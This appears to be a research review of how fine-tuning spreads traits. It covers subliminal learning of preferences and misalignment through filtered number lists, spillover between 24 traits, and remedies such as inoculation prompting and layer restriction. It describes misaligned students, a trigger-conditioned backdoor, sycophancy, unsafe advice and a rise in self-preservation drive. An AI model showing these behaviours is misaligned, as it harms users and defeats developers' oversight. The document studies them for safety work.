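People who read the training examples may not notice everything a model can learn from them. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Feng and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats.

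After training on 25,800 of these lists, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time if training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time if training used a rank-1 adapter. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each weight matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use. The examples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training method.

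Penalties on large changes to the weights also strengthened the preference for cats, and so did more lists, provided they were new. Feng and colleagues suspect that the preference is part of a simple way to fit the numbers, which any pressure towards simple solutions would favour. The effect of more lists also makes sense in terms of the version space, because new examples rule out more alternatives to the model that produced them, which had the preference for cats.

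Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect comes from adapters of intermediate rank and disappears at very low and very high ranks. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. Adapters aren't essential to the effect, since Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model without an adapter.

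The first researchers to study subliminal learning thought that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. When they do, and under certain other conditions, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. Several later results fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) paired teachers and students from different model families, OLMo and Qwen, and tested preferences for three animals. No student chose its teacher's animal clearly more often after training. For example, Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

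Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points. A student from another model family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

Tang and colleagues separated the effect of sharing starting weights from the effect of sharing the order of pretraining data. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights that differed in one or both. For each combination, they trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and how much their probability of naming the animal typically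 rose.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model therefore makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't necessary. The last median excludes the 81% of students that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller. But the largest gain between unrelated models was 61 points, so using a different base model doesn't guarantee safety.

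Students can pick up misalignment as well as a fondness for cats. Askin and colleagues made teachers from Llama-3.1-8B that gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. The teachers answered harmless prompts, and another model filtered out any misaligned answers. Students trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, or 26% when the training data were the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems.

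In another test, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored their words, but the student's misalignment rate still rose to 67%. The rate was 22% when the student trained on standard solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher hadn't written, and had to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. If another model supplies either the text or the scores, the developer therefore needs to know that the model is safe, as well as checking the text of the examples.

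### How well developers can predict spillover

These surprises show that developers' knowledge is incomplete. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured how incomplete it is across 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. The study used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base model behind it, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

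For each trait, they fine-tuned each model on 50 answers that displayed it, then measured all 24 traits with at least 100 questions each. *Spillover* is the change in one trait caused by training on examples of another. They also tried to bring out each trait in three other ways: with an instruction, with eight examples in the prompt, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for displaying it. Across all the methods, spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait.

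The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the effects.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to the same model to display the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
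| Reinforcement learning of the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

A trial run on another model was thus the best guide, much as small proxy models help developers choose pretraining text. But a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in the rankings. It may also overstate how similar the models' biases are, since all three learned from the same answers. Hunter and colleagues point out that an answer written to display one trait usually shows signs of others, so some of the apparent shared bias may come from the examples.

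Much of the spillover had little to do with the intended trait. Qwen3.5-9B tended to move towards its base model whatever it was learning, and its average changes correlated at 0.88 with its original differences from the base model. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant. A developer who has both the base model and the assistant can therefore predict part of the spillover without understanding how the model interprets the examples.

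Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced different patterns of spillover, and the best way to predict the reinforcement learning pattern was to run reinforcement learning on the other models (0.63). A forecast made for one training method may therefore be inaccurate for another, just as changing the optimiser can change which boundary a linear classifier learns.

Some of the side effects were hard to predict. Examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with requests to harm someone, by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, though we would expect the opposite from human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient increased its drive for self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

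Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model with only one random seed. Seeds can make a large difference, so chance may explain some of the spillover that no method predicted. Of the 240 runs, they also left out 24 that had failed to produce the intended trait.

Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning, and used this to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. But they fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method doesn't show in advance whether training will be safe. It could help a developer decide what to test next after training.

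### One relation across five models

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that developers can foresee a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY repairs and social problems. They also trained models to flatter users and agree with their mistakes about law or medicine, and tested for this sycophancy on other subjects.

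To compare the rates of bad answers, the researchers converted them to positions on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If z is the converted rate, the results for each pair of subjects lay close to a straight line,

z(untrained subject) = α + β · z(trained subject).

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the trained subject gives them 31% of the time in the other subject. If the first rate rises to 84%, the second rises to 54%.

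Models of different sizes and families lay close to the same line. This is much more informative than a correlation between the two rates, since more training would be expected to raise both. For medicine and DIY, a single line explained 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along its line. The pattern also held when the researchers used the stricter scoring system from the original study of emergent misalignment, which classified only 4% of answers as unsafe, compared with 25% under their own system.

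The quality of the fit varied between models. When the researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on sports and tested it on medicine, the slope β was 0.16, while for the other four models it ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer who had fitted the line to those four would have expected OLMo-3-7B's unsafe medical advice to increase much faster than it did.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by leaving out each of the five models in turn, fitting the line to the other four, and predicting the results for the one left out. They scored the predictions so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the left-out model's average. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points in both cases, so the scores for unsafe advice were lower partly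 because the same error lowers the score more when a model's rates vary little.

With an error of 10 points, a developer can estimate roughly how far a problem will spread. But the developer needs the line for that pair of subjects, so someone must already have tested other models on both. The method can't help with a subject that nobody has thought to test. It also follows a single trait from one subject to another, whereas most of the surprises Hunter and colleagues found were changes in other traits.

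### The same insecure code at different checkpoints

Wen and colleagues, whose prompting tests had shown sudden swings between successive checkpoints, also fine-tuned checkpoints of the same kind on insecure code and measured the change in how likely the models were to choose misaligned answers to general questions. The direction of the change reversed several times over the course of pretraining, so the same code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Each result was an average over four random seeds, so variation between seeds alone is unlikely to explain the reversals.

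This is hard to reconcile with a rising line, where more bad behaviour in the trained subject always goes with more bad behaviour elsewhere. A checkpoint that learned to write insecure code but became safer in other ways can't have moved up such a line. The two findings would conflict if they concerned the same models and the same kind of task, but they differ in both.

Mukherjee and colleagues used finished assistants, while Wen and colleagues used models still in pretraining, and later training may make models' biases more alike. The tests of unsafe advice also varied only the subject, since the task was always giving advice, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily between subjects than between tasks. Going from code to questions about a marriage changes both. The most likely reading is that the spread of misalignment is fairly regular among finished assistants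 doing similar tasks, and much less so outside those conditions. Drawing the line for a series of checkpoints would test this directly.

Wen and colleagues also compared two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and one after 4.9 trillion. They picked the first because it did consistently well on their prompting tests, and the second because it did badly. Both then received the same general fine-tuning, with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. Afterwards, the researchers tried to get harmful answers from the models by writing the first words for them to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for resistance, and the later one 21%.

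The result supports the second premise of the fragility argument, because identical examples made one model much safer than the other. The study of pretraining seeds found something similar with artificial facts. But the safety result also weakens the third premise, because tests that took little compute had pointed to the better checkpoint before fine-tuning. The comparison involved only a few checkpoints, so it is unclear how reliable such tests are.

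### Making the result depend less on the model's bias

Teaching theory suggests adding examples for which the possible rules give different answers. A developer who needs a model to produce insecure code, perhaps to test a security tool, could include good answers to personal questions in the training data. These contradict the rule "harm the user" but fit the narrower rule "when asked for code, write insecure code".

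Askin and colleagues also trained already misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced misalignment to nearly zero, regardless of which combination had caused it. The tendency to learn broad rules helps here, because a few kinds of good example can correct behaviour in many situations. The researchers suggest that the correction was easy because the models had already had extensive safety training. Since misalignment is tied more closely to the task than to the subject, a developer who can't vary everything should probably vary the tasks first.

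Varied examples help only if they cover the differences that matter. Hunter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so tests without it would have missed the misalignment. Adding more examples of the same kind can even make the result worse, as the growing preference for cats showed.

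Developers can also change what the examples mean by giving a reason for them. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to training examples of bad behaviour that asks for that behaviour, such as a request for insecure code. Two studies from 2025, which Hunter and colleagues summarise, found that this reduces emergent misalignment. According to the studies, the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change.

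The standard training loss shows how this could work. If a model gives the example answer a probability of p, the loss pushes up that answer's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose a model would write the insecure code 1% of the time unasked and 90% of the time when asked. The initial push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model can fit the examples almost perfectly by following instructions, as it already does, although the instruction doesn't rule out the broad rule.

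A behaviour learned under one instruction can also stay tied to it. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. This is encouraging for inoculation prompting, since developers can remove the instruction after training. But the learned behaviour may return if a user writes something similar to the instruction.

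Developers can also state the principle behind the examples. Hunter and colleagues didn't combine principles with examples in training, but their tests of written instructions give some idea of what to expect. Telling a model to display a trait caused about as much spillover, relative to the intended change, as the other methods did, but the spillover was more consistent between models. Its correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning on examples and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. Written instructions may therefore make side effects easier to predict without making them smaller. The figure of 0.83 comes from only two models, because the base model can't take such instructions.

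The wording of a principle can have side effects. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model to like bears, using documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. When this statement came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher liked bears about as much but passed much less of the preference on to its students. Testing only whether the teacher had absorbed the principle would have missed this difference.

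A developer might also try to limit how much the model changes, but general limits are unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that low-rank adapters and penalties on large weights reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects mainly when they also weakened what the model learned in the trained subject. For subliminal learning, similar limits made the transfer stronger.

Restricting which layers can change was more effective. A network processes its input through a series of layers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three with training only the last three. For medicine and DIY, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. They also compared pairs of models that gave unsafe answers in the trained subject at almost the same rate. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers in other subjects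 in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. At lower rates the difference was often close to zero, and for sycophancy the choice of layers made almost no difference.

Training only the last layers also limits the spread of things the developer does want the model to learn. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a given improvement on those passages again brought less improvement on other kinds of text or other languages if they trained only the later layers. This remedy is therefore most useful when the examples contain something that should stay narrow. If the examples show behaviour that the developer wants everywhere, it may keep the model from extending that behaviour to new situations.
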